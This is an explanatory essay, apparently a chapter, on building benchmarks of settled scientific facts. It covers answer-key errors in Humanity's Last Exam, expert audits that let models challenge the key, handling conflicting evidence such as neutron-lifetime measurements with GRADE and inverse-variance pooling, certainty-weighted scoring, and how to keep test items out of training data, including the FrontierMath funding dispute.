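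The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded by having experts review a subset of its biology, chemistry and health questions. They report a disagreement rate of about 18%. (A separate estimate for the exam's public set was 15.4%.) When they recounted the subset under a stricter rule, which flagged a question if even one reviewer disagreed, the rate rose to 25%. They describe this rule as close to FutureHouse's method.

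If they are right about that, the counting rule accounts for 7 of the 11 points between the two audits. The rest could come from the added health questions, from corrections to the exam between the audits, or from checking answers against papers in one audit and against experts' judgment in the other. Both organisations also had an interest in the result. FutureHouse was demonstrating a tool for finding errors in the literature, and the organisers were defending their own exam.

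Neither counting the questions with at least one objection nor counting those with a majority of objections gives the true rate of key errors. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong and three reviewers check every question. Each reviewer independently objects to a wrong key 60% of the time and to a correct one 10% of the time. About 40% of the questions will then get at least one objection, and about 15% will get at least two. A single objection is therefore a good reason to recheck a question but a poor basis for reporting an error rate, and a majority rule will miss some wrong keys.

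Phan and colleagues point out that expert-level tests generally show this much disagreement, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. That may be a fair defence of an exam at the edge of human knowledge, but an item doesn't belong in a set of settled facts if specialists still disagree about it after reading the evidence, whichever of them is right.

### Why the difficulty check favoured wrong keys

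FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. A model can fail because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong and the model's correct answer doesn't match it, and the difficulty check could not distinguish these cases.

To estimate the possible effect roughly, treat each of the 70,000 attempts as one question and suppose that 3% of them, or 2,100, had wrong keys. Almost all of these would pass the check, because a model would be marked right only if it made the same mistake as the contributor. If 95% passed, then before any reviewer saw a question, wrong keys would account for about 2,000 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 15%, five times their original share.

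The 3% is invented, and contributors may have made several attempts at the same question, so this is not an estimate of the exam's error rate. But the effect grows as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive while nearly all the questions with wrong keys still do. If 6,500 questions had survived instead of 13,000, the same 2,000 with wrong keys would have made up about 31% of them.

Human review was supposed to remove these questions, but reviewers did not have to check a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. The rationales that take longest to verify probably belong to the hardest and most obscure questions. A contributor could submit a subtly wrong answer in good faith, pass both stages, and perhaps win a prize.

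A builder should never admit an item *because* models fail it. Failure is a better reason to recheck the key. Dropping every item that strong models miss is no better, because it would remove many wrong keys but also the sound items that show where models go wrong.

### The corrected versions

The organisers had begun looking for errors well before FutureHouse's audit. About a month after the exam's release, Scale AI announced a "bug bounty" that offered rewards to people who reported major errors in its questions and answers. The later audits suggest that the bounty missed many. Volunteers look at the questions that interest them and earn nothing for confirming that an item is sound, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many errors are left.

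FutureHouse released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, of chemistry and biology questions that both its software and human reviewers had validated. It should contain fewer answer-key errors than the original. It may also give inflated scores to systems that search the literature as FutureHouse's agents do, because those agents helped decide which questions stayed. Phan and colleagues revised their paper to include the new audits and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating in response to feedback.

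A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" can therefore refer to any of several sets of questions, and comparing two models means little unless both were tested on the same set. The audits would have taken less work before release. Writing a blind second answer to each of 321 questions would have been a large but manageable job for a team of specialists, and it would have caught some of the errors before anyone published a score.

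### Letting models challenge the key

The exam's organisers used model failures to select questions. Huang and colleagues use disagreements between a model and the key to find errors in the key, in a procedure they call audit-then-score. An item begins with a verdict and a written rationale from a human expert. The procedure then has five steps:

1. A model, the "challenger", judges every item.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key, it must supply a rationale with evidence.
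3. An auditor compares that rationale with the one on file and accepts the change only if the new evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The builder applies the accepted changes and gives the result a new version number.
5. Only then does the builder score the challenger, against the new version.

Challenging the answer key can expose errors, as it did for one claim in SciFact, the dataset of biomedical claims described earlier. SciFact labeled the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The cited study had found no convincing link between *common* variants of the CHEK2 gene and the disease. But when Huang and colleagues tested a model on the claim, its answer disputed the label on the grounds that rare variants do raise the risk. The study had looked at one rare variant, and carriers had about twice the odds of breast cancer, although the result just missed statistical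 significance. An expert reviewer agreed that the label was wrong.

The model disagreed with SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of these, the cited abstract did not support the label. For the other 17, experts compared the model's rationale with SciFact's without knowing which was which. They sided with the model on 4 and with SciFact on 6, and could not decide on 7. Reviewing only these 29 claims therefore uncovered 16 labels that were wrong or that their own evidence did not support.

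The main experiment tested whether human auditors would use such challenges well. The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and environmental engineering, and each had published at least one first-author paper on the subject. They wrote research questions in their own specialties, AI systems wrote reports in answer, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students knew that the material contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

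The labellers scored 60.8% on the hidden claims when working alone. They then went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger challenger, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9%. The paper counts the initial labelling as a round, so it reports four rounds.

The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time. The audits took less of it than the initial labelling, which accounted for about two-thirds of the experts' effort on the main set of 621 claims. The number of claims that needed attention fell to 361 in the first audit round and 182 in the last. A team with less time could audit a random sample of the disagreements. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, accuracy still reached 89.5% when three-quarters of the disagreements were audited in each round, but only 76.2% when a quarter were.

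### Do the experts simply defer to the model?

One objection is that people who read a fluent argument tend to move towards its conclusion. If the model is usually right, simply deferring to it would make them more accurate, and the audit would add nothing to the model's own judgement.

Huang and colleagues published a breakdown that allows a partial test. For each hidden claim, it records whether the expert was right at first, whether the model was right, and whether the expert was right after seeing the model's rationale. Converted from percentages into numbers of claims, out of 143, the results are:

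| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts weighed the arguments rather than always deferring to the model. They changed their minds on 32 of the 40 claims (80%) where the model was right and they were wrong, but on only 4 of the 23 (17%) where the model was wrong and they were right. They finished with 115 correct answers, compared with 104 for the model alone.

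This is good evidence against the simple form of the objection, but it covers only the weakest challenger. The final column adds up to about 80% correct, which matches only the first audit round. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes but may defend them more persuasively, and the breakdown cannot show whether the experts resisted its arguments for wrong answers.

The bottom row shows 16 claims that the expert and the model both got wrong, none of which were corrected. The procedure sends an item to the auditor only when the model's answer differs from the key, so it misses errors that both share. Shared errors are especially likely in a set of scientific facts, because the model under test was trained on much of the same literature that the key's writers have read. Using challenger models from several developers would help a little, but the random audit of undisputed items is better protection.

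Huang and colleagues made most of the hidden claims by taking a real sentence from a report and introducing an error, such as swapping two citations, changing "one in 1,000" to "one in 300" or turning one of several factors into the main one. Getting a known answer this way takes little work, since the team only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The remaining claims were narrow statements that a cited source clearly supported. When the experts later saw how the team had made the claims, they confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

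But 120 of the 143 were altered sentences. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, higher than the experts scored either working alone or after the first audit. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the experts growing more suspicious rather than judging better, and the overall score doesn't distinguish the two. At 90.9%, they still had 13 answers wrong. They must have caught at least 107 of the altered sentences, but they could have accepted as few as 10 of the 23 sound ones.

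An overly suspicious checker would throw out true claims from a settled-fact set, so a builder who copies the method should use equal numbers of sound and altered claims and report the accuracy on each. A literature-search program easily finds swapped citations and altered numbers, so the gain may be smaller on subtler errors. Some of the planted errors should therefore be ones that can't be found by checking a single source, such as a claim that one famous study supports but later trials contradict.

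There is a further problem with scoring the challengers. The model that came out best on the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Eval, had also supplied the challenges in the last two audit rounds. Every accepted challenge moved the key towards its verdicts. Many of those changes were no doubt correct, but competing systems had no similar chance to argue their case against the final key. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. A simpler rule is to leave any model that helped revise the key out of the comparison. (Showing items to an outside model also risks leaking them.)

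They also tried replacing the human auditors with models, which worked reasonably well on the hidden claims, and they plan to rely mainly on models for future updates. This seems unwise for a set meant to establish whether models can be trusted about science, because a model may share the challenger's mistakes and the builder would then have no independent way to notice them. Human auditors are affordable here because a settled-fact set is small and the number of disagreements falls with each round.

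### Faults to look for

Most of the faults that the audits uncovered fall into a few recurring types, and the second specialist can check for them while answering:

- *Ambiguous wording.* One general fact-checking set includes the claim that "Lawson was first established in 1975". This is true of the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store in 1939. The second specialist should restate the question in her own words before answering it, so that the writer can see whether she read it as intended. Words such as "remarkable" and "important" are ambiguous in another way, because they ask for an opinion.

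- *Trick questions.* Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have only ever made five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Someone who knows the subject well could reasonably give another answer. If the difficulty lies in guessing what the writer had in mind, the item measures nothing useful about science.

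- *Answers true in only one source.* Another question asked how long a pharmacist can keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The key gave one hour and cited the US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules, and traced the likely confusion to a slide in a presentation. The writer should cite the original document, and the second specialist should look for support that doesn't derive from it. If a search finds only one paper, or several that all cite the same one, the claim probably failed the threshold of evidence in the first place.

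- *Missing conditions.* "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" leaves out the word "common", and with it the difference between a defensible claim and a false one. SciFact also labelled as false the claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell, on the strength of one experiment in one setting. In other tissues and conditions they do contribute. The question should state the population, dose, comparison and outcome wherever changing one of them would change the answer. Absolute words such as "never" and "entirely" need particular care, since a single exception makes the listed answer wrong.

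## Setting an answer when the evidence conflicts

A free neutron, one outside an atomic nucleus, lasts a little under 15 minutes on average before it decays. Physicists measure this lifetime in two ways. In bottle experiments, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after a set time. In beam experiments, they send neutrons through a detector and count the protons produced when some of them decay. According to CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026), the most precise averages are 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds from magnetic bottles and 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds from beams. The 10.3-second gap is about five times its uncertainty. Representatives of every running experiment met in September 2025 to discuss the gap, which remains unexplained. A test builder can't settle which figure belongs in the answer key by rewording the question or consulting a careful second specialist, because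 both figures are accurately reported results of good experiments.

### Four ways to handle a disagreement

The builder can first check whether a less precise claim is already settled. The two main methods of measuring the neutron's lifetime disagree on the exact value, but both put it between 14 and 15 minutes, so an item that asks only for that range has a settled answer. If rewording doesn't help, the builder can leave the item out, list the better-supported answer, record a graded label, or make "uncertain" the correct answer.

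Leaving a disputed item out is the safest choice for the main score, and the set loses little if there are plenty of other candidates. But a set with no disputed claims can't be used to test whether a model reports a dispute or confidently picks a side.

Listing the better-supported answer makes sense when one side has much stronger evidence, as the side with the randomised trials did for beta-carotene. It is risky when the builder chooses that answer only by counting studies, because the studies in the majority may share a flaw.

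A graded label keeps information that the other choices discard. It distinguishes a claim with an 80% chance of being true from one with a 55% chance, so a model that gives probabilities can earn credit for reflecting that difference. But somebody has to choose the number, and even if the claim later turns out to be true, nobody will know whether 80% was a better label than 70%.

Readers need models to answer "uncertain" when the evidence doesn't decide a question, and making that the correct answer tests whether a model does. The existence of a dispute can also be a settled fact. In January 2026, for example, the answer to "Do beam and bottle measurements of the neutron lifetime agree within their stated errors?" was "no". "Uncertain" can mean that nobody has studied the question, that the studies are too small, or that good studies disagree, so the answer options should separate these cases.

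*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a study of how models treat altered medical evidence, includes a prompt instructing the model to lean towards "Uncertain" when the evidence looks weak, contradictory or implausible. A model given that instruction will probably choose "uncertain" more often than it would otherwise, so two scores are comparable only if the prompts match. The builder should also report accuracy separately for items where "uncertain" is the right answer. If there are 30 of these in a set of 100, a model that always chooses "uncertain" scores 30% with no knowledge of science.

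For most test sets, it is probably best to keep disputed claims out of the main score and put a few well-documented disputes in a separate section where "uncertain" is a correct answer. Graded labels are worth the effort mainly where experts have already published the grades.

### Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

To say that one answer has better support, a builder needs a consistent way to judge support. In medicine the usual one is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. *Core GRADE 1* (2025) opens a seven-part series in the *BMJ* that presents the system's essentials. Reviewers rate one outcome at a time:

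1. They state what they are rating, including how big an effect has to be to count. Under *Core GRADE 2* (2025), the threshold can be zero or the smallest difference that would matter to patients.
2. They set a starting level by study design. Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high, and studies without random assignment start at low.
3. They lower the rating for serious problems, usually by one level for each and sometimes by two. The possible problems are flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), results that differ for no apparent reason (inconsistency), patients or treatments unlike those in the claim (indirectness), a confidence interval that crosses the threshold (imprecision), and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished (publication bias).
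4. They consider raising the rating if well-conducted studies without random assignment show a large or very large effect.
5. They record the result as high, moderate, low or very low.

Suppose six randomised trials have tested a migraine drug. The rating starts at high. In the trials that contribute most to the pooled result, patients knew which treatment they were getting, so the reviewers take off a level. Three trials found a large benefit and three found none, with nothing to explain the difference, so they take off another. The claim that the drug prevents migraines is therefore rated low and stays out of the main set. But if the three trials without a benefit had all used half the dose, the reviewers could treat the two doses as separate claims. The inconsistency would disappear, and the claim about the full dose might qualify.

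The threshold in step 1 affects whether a review's evidence grade applies to an item. A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines found that two doses of Shanchol cut cases by 37% over one year, with a confidence interval of 15 to 53%, and rated the evidence as high. That grade applies to an item on whether the vaccine reduces cholera, because the whole interval is above zero. It doesn't apply if the item is about a reduction of at least 25%, because that figure is inside the interval and a reviewer using it as the threshold would normally lower the grade by one level for imprecision. The same review rates the evidence at two years as only moderate, although the estimated reduction is larger, at 64%. A grade therefore carries over only to an item with the same outcome, follow-up time and threshold.

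The builder can use GRADE to rate how far to trust the answer that the pooled evidence favours, but not to choose the answer. Each step involves judgement, so two people should grade every item independently. GRADE suits treatments better than fields such as astronomy, where all the evidence would start with a low rating.

### Pooling measurements that disagree

Physicists have a more mechanical method. They average the measurements and give the precise ones more weight. In inverse-variance pooling, each measurement *x* gets a weight *w* equal to 1 divided by the square of its error:

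mean = Σ(w·x) ÷ Σw

error of the mean = 1 ÷ √Σw

The illustrative values for the neutron lifetime are 877.8 ± 0.4 seconds from the bottles and 887.7 ± 2.2 seconds from the beam. The weights are 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25 and 1 ÷ 2.2² ≈ 0.21, so the bottle figure counts about 30 times as much. The weighted mean is about 878.1 seconds, with an error of 0.4 seconds.

That error is too small to believe, because it takes no account of the 9.9-second gap between the two results. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles the standard values for particle physics, corrects for this with a scale factor. The method appears in the introduction to the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024). Its compilers add up how far the *N* measurements lie from the mean, relative to their errors:

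χ² = Σ w·(x − mean)²

If the errors are honest, χ² should be close to *N* − 1. Here it is 19.6, against an expected value of 1. At least one experiment has probably understated its error, but nobody knows which, so the compilers assume that all of them did so by the same factor:

S = √(χ² ÷ (N − 1)) = √19.6 ≈ 4.4

Multiplying the error by S widens it from 0.4 to 1.7 seconds, which gives 878.1 ± 1.7.

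The scale factor widens the error range without changing the mean. The wider range ends at about 879.8 seconds, still 8 seconds below the beam result, so it indicates the conflict but doesn't include both results. If the two methods had been equally precise, say 878 ± 1 and 888 ± 1, the same procedure would give 883 ± 5. That range reaches both results, but neither method found 883, so an answer key that listed it would be wrong whichever method is right.

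The Group wouldn't apply the formula mechanically to this pair. Its compilers may refuse to average results when χ² is very large compared with *N* − 1. They also leave relatively imprecise experiments out of the calculation of S, and they would leave out the beam result because its uncertainty exceeds their cutoff, about 1.7 seconds for these figures.

For the neutron lifetime, the Particle Data Group has chosen the bottle results over the beam result. The Particle Data Group (2017) averaged both kinds and got 880.2 ± 1.0 seconds, with the beam experiment contributing 11.2 of the total χ² of 18.2. The Particle Data Group (2020) left the beam result out of the average. The current listing, *n MEAN LIFE*, gives 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds from eight bottle experiments, with a scale factor of 1.8. It also gives the average with the beam result included, 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds, so readers can see how much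 the exclusion changes the average.

There is a good case for that choice, because the eight bottle results come from several kinds of trap and only one beam experiment has comparable precision. But all the bottle experiments could share a fault, such as neutrons escaping without decaying, which would make the lifetime look too short. The scale factor of 1.8 also means that the bottle results disagree with one another more than their stated errors allow. A builder who wants a number could list the Group's value and accept anything within a few seconds of it, but the item on 14 to 15 minutes is safer.

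### Graded labels from climate reports

Builders who want graded labels should look for ones that experts have already assigned. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes thousands. It gives many statements in its reports a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

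In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) used software to pull 8,094 sentences with confidence labels from three recent IPCC reports. They set 300 aside as a test set and edited by hand those that were unclear out of context. The labels run from low to very high, because "very low" rarely appears in the final reports. In June 2023 the team asked three models to guess the label of each test sentence. GPT-4 did best, with 47% right after seeing four examples, while three people without expertise averaged 36%.

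Lacombe and colleagues also turned the labels into numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high. For each step up in the experts' label, GPT-4's average guess rose by only about a third of a step. All three models placed "low" and "medium" statements too high, which the team calls overconfidence. That term fits Cohere's Command-XL, whose guesses were about 0.7 of a step too high overall, but it fits GPT-4 less well because GPT-4's guesses were nearly right on average. A model that couldn't tell the levels apart and guessed near the middle would also place the low statements too high.

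GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told the levels apart better in the report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended than in the two published later. The team suspected that the models were partly remembering the text, though the reports also cover different subjects. Both models are long out of date, but a builder shouldn't assume that newer reasoning models do better, because *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses the same sentences, reports that too much reasoning makes a model's confidence less accurate.

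The IPCC reports confidence separately from probability, for which it uses terms such as "likely", so it can have high confidence that an event is unlikely. A builder who converted "medium confidence" into 50% would be inventing a number. The confidence levels do have an order, so the simplest fair penalty is the number of steps between the model's answer and the label. When the label is a probability, the usual penalty is the squared difference between the two. If the label is 0.8, the penalty is 0.01 for an answer of 0.9 and 0.36 for an answer of 0.2.

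### Giving doubtful items less weight

Once every item has a certainty grade, a builder could put them all into one score and let the doubtful ones count for less. If *s* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is:

score = Σ(w·s) ÷ Σw

Unequal weights make a score noisier than the number of items suggests. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

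effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

With 100 items at each of the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights add up to 160 and their squares to 126, so the effective sample size is 160² ÷ 126, or about 203. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for 300 equally weighted items.

Even 203 is generous, because the formula accounts for noise in the model's answers but not for mistakes in the key. On yes-or-no items, two models that are truly right 90% and 60% of the time should score 30 points apart if the key is always right. If each listed answer has only a 75% chance of being right, their expected scores are 70% and 55%, a gap of 15 points. If that chance is 55%, the expected gap is only 3 points.

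This suggests a principled way to set the weights, at least for yes-or-no items:

w = 2 × (probability that the listed answer is right) − 1

The rule gives a weight of 1 to an item whose answer is certain, 0.5 to one whose answer has a 75% chance of being right and 0.1 to one whose answer has a 55% chance. If the weights in the example come from this rule, the 300 items separate two models about as well as 126 sound items would. The 100 sound items contribute 100 of that, the middle group 25 and the bottom group 1. Reviewing the bottom group is then hardly worth the effort, because each of its 100 items needs a specialist, a second specialist and perhaps an adjudicator.

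The rule needs a probability for each certainty grade, and GRADE doesn't supply one. For the moderate grade, for example, a builder could estimate it by taking claims that reviewers rated moderate ten years ago and counting how many have since been reversed. Until someone does that, the weights are opinions, and a developer could choose weights that raise its own model's score without changing any answers. The people who set the weights should have no stake in the models under test, and they should publish the weights before anyone runs a model.

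They should also check whether the ranking depends on the weights. In this invented example, each group has 100 items:

| | High certainty | Moderate | Low | Weights 1, 0.5, 0.1 | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 81.9% | 73.3% |
| Model B | 86% | 80% | 70% | 83.1% | 78.7% |

Model B leads in both overall scores, but Model A leads on the items with the most reliable answers. If those items have a weight of 1, A leads overall whenever the other two weights add up to less than 0.4. There is no strong case for choosing 0.6 over 0.3, so an honest evaluator would report that the order depends on the weights.

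To check how much a test set's ranking of models depends on the weights, the builder can recompute it with equal weights, with the high-certainty items alone, and with a few hundred random sets of weights that never give a lower certainty grade more weight than a higher one. If the leader changes often, the models that take the lead should share first place. If the builder publishes each model's mark on every item, outsiders can repeat the check with their own weights. Where only the high-certainty items have secure answers, a separate score for each grade is simpler than any weighting and loses less information.

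### How well models handle conflicting studies

Whether "uncertain" items are worth the effort depends on whether models get them wrong. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests this with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares an outcome under one treatment with the same outcome under another. The model receives the studies the reviewers relied on, but not the review itself, and chooses among "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion. "Insufficient data" means there wasn't enough data to analyse.

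Of the 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. The models were more accurate where the reviewers rated the evidence more highly. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to commit to a definite answer. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. A prompt that told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem.

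Part of the gap may exist because the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstracts of the rest. Flaws such as poor blinding often don't show up in an abstract, and Cochrane's reviewers would normally have read the whole paper.

Another result is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's answer and 41% of the time when none did. But Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which studies agreed, showing it one study at a time and counting a study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. A model that gets the right answer from every study separately will usually get it from all of them together, so the figures may reflect how well the model reads individual studies as much as how well it resolves conflicts.

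Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, found a similar weakness in GPT-5 when it answered without sources. It got 67.8% of their questions from Cochrane reviews right, but its rating of the evidence's quality, on a five-level scale, matched the answer key only 38.8% of the time. When it answered that there wasn't enough evidence, it was right in 30% of cases. Some of these misses may be errors in the answer key, which GPT-4o wrote from the reviews' abstracts. When the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's questions by hand, 86 were fully consistent with the source.

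*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 2026 models on a harder task. The models must find the evidence online and write a conclusion, with the Cochrane review itself blocked. Software splits the model's and the reviewers' conclusions into single statements. It then calculates how many of the model's statements the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and how many of the reviewers' conclusions the model covered. The two results are combined into an F1 score between 0 and 1. One of the newest models tested, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 0.411, compared with 0.337 for the best system in the main experiment.

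Omissions lower an F1 score as well as false statements, so a score of 0.41 doesn't mean that 59% of what the model wrote was false. The marking is also imprecise. Two doctors who judged whether the reviews supported individual statements reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.52. Still, the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the team submitted them as answers, so imprecise marking can't explain most of the shortfall. Jung and colleagues closely read 20 logs of the systems at work, and 18 showed errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of findings that the evidence left "very uncertain".

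*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of papers on microbes and cancer, is more encouraging. On structured tasks with individual papers, the researchers couldn't distinguish GPT-5 models from experts. They still list spotting contradictions and criticising methods among the skills that need work. Models seem better at appraising one study than at drawing a conclusion from several conflicting ones, and a test set of clear-cut claims would not reveal that weakness.

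### If the experts are wrong or partisan

All these methods end in expert judgement, and experts can be wrong together. The neutron lifetime may be an example. Every measurement in the Particle Data Group's listing from 1989 to 2003 with an error below five seconds fell between 882.6 and 889.2 seconds, and beam and bottle experiments agreed. In 2005 a bottle experiment gave 878.5 ± 0.8 seconds and looked like an outlier. The official average is now 878.3. One team that had published 885.4 seconds in 2000, with an error of about 1, later revised its corrections and got 881.6. The Group's compilers warn that the main body of data is wrong fairly often, and that no averaging formula handles that case and a stray outlier equally well.

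The usual reply is that consensus has a good record, which is reassuring about an average item but not about any particular one. Most of the Group's values have become more precise over the decades without moving far, and Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which most Cochrane conclusions stayed stable when reviewers updated them. But a conclusion that more research is needed can stay stable for a long time without being informative.

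A better reply is that a well-documented key lets critics find the mistake. The Group lists the measurements it leaves out, often with its reasons, so anyone who trusts the beam result can recalculate the average. Critics can't check a poll of experts this way. For the same reason, an item should rest on studies rather than on the authority of the body that reviewed them. The reported results of a trial also stay the same when a government replaces the members of an advisory panel.

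A test set is most open to the charge of partisanship when it mixes facts with advice. Whether a policy is worthwhile depends on values, so that question does not belong in the set, but the size of a measured effect may. For politically contested subjects, the builder can invite a qualified specialist who doubts the consensus to challenge an item with evidence that meets the same threshold. An adjudicator should decide the challenge, since otherwise a single sceptic could veto any item. Reporting the score with and without the contested items shows readers how much it depends on them. These safeguards work less well for graded labels such as the IPCC's, because the labels partly measure agreement among experts, and a critic who distrusts those experts has no separate figure to check.

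None of this would have kept an item written in 2003 from wrongly giving the neutron's lifetime as 886 seconds. Good experiments using two independent methods agreed on that value. If the item had asked whether the lifetime is between 14 and 15 minutes, the answer "yes" would have been correct then and would still be correct now.

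## Keeping the set out of training data and out of reach

Physicists have been publishing neutron lifetimes of between 14 and 15 minutes since at least 1989, so any current model has almost certainly been trained on one. A builder who uses that range in a test set can keep the question secret but can't remove the fact from the published literature. Most safeguards against contamination protect only the question and its listed answer.

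### Wording, answer and fact

The *wording* of an item is the text of the question, and the *answer* is its entry in the key. The *fact* is the scientific result, however people report it. The fact behind the beta-carotene item is public (and researchers have found Cochrane reviews in an open training corpus), but a careful builder can keep the wording and the listed answer private.

A model trained on a test question and its answer can score well by matching text, and may still get the fact wrong when a scientist asks about it in other words. A developer who has only the questions can look up the answers or train the model on the topics they cover. Training on text that states the fact but doesn't include the test question is legitimate.

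| Safeguard | Protects the wording? | Protects the answer? | Protects the fact? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker string in every file | If developers filter | If developers filter | No | Relies on developers' cooperation |
| Private items | Mostly | Yes | No | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Items newer than the training cut-off | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | Partly | New results are seldom settled |
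| Newly written claims | Until publication | Until publication | No | Specialists' time |
| Results withheld until predictions are in | No | Yes | Yes | Researchers must hold back results |

### Marker strings and private items

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that the builder puts in every file of the set. Developers can search their training data for it and delete any file that contains it. An outsider can prompt a finished model to complete the string. If the model succeeds, its training data contained the string, though perhaps only on a page that discusses it. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it doesn't keep the set out of training data unless developers filter for it, and it can't protect a question that somebody copies to a forum without it.

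Keeping the items private is stronger, but how much it protects depends on where the test runs. Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *SFBench*, distinguish three arrangements:

- Developers download the items and run the test on their own machines.
- Developers run the test inside a container, a sealed software environment that the evaluator supplies to limit what the model can use.
- Developers hand over their system in a container, and the evaluator runs it on items that nobody else sees.

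An evaluator can keep the wording from the developer only by running the model on its own machines. Companies rarely hand over their best models, so the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers. This happened even with FrontierMath, a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The institute's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest problems by hand, on the ChatGPT website. That sent the problems through OpenAI's servers, though the institute could keep the solutions to itself. A builder should get a written promise that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them, and should assume after the first run that the developer may know the wording.

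Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Humanity's Last Exam also had many errors and most of its questions were public. But outsiders could audit that exam, and they can't audit a private set. The blind second answers and the random audit therefore matter more when the items are private. A small public sample also helps. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which is enough for readers to judge the style of the questions but not the accuracy of the key.

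### Who may see the items: the FrontierMath dispute

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only around the time of that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor for the institute then complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either.

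Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, though the contract did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

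The institute acknowledged in its reply to the LessWrong post that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check, and the institute was still finalising the holdout set meant to make checking possible. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the model scored closer to 10% when the institute ran its own test in April 2025. Changes to the model, or more computing time per problem in OpenAI's run, could explain the gap without any misuse of the problems. Either way, a score from the company that owns the questions is a poor basis for purchasing or policy decisions.

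In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objects to FrontierMath's 50-problem holdout because OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements. A company in that position could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or train its model on similar ones. This would take real effort for FrontierMath, where a typical problem occupies a specialist for hours and the hardest ones take days. But withholding only the answers would give almost no protection to a set of settled facts, because anyone with the question can find the answer in the literature in an afternoon.

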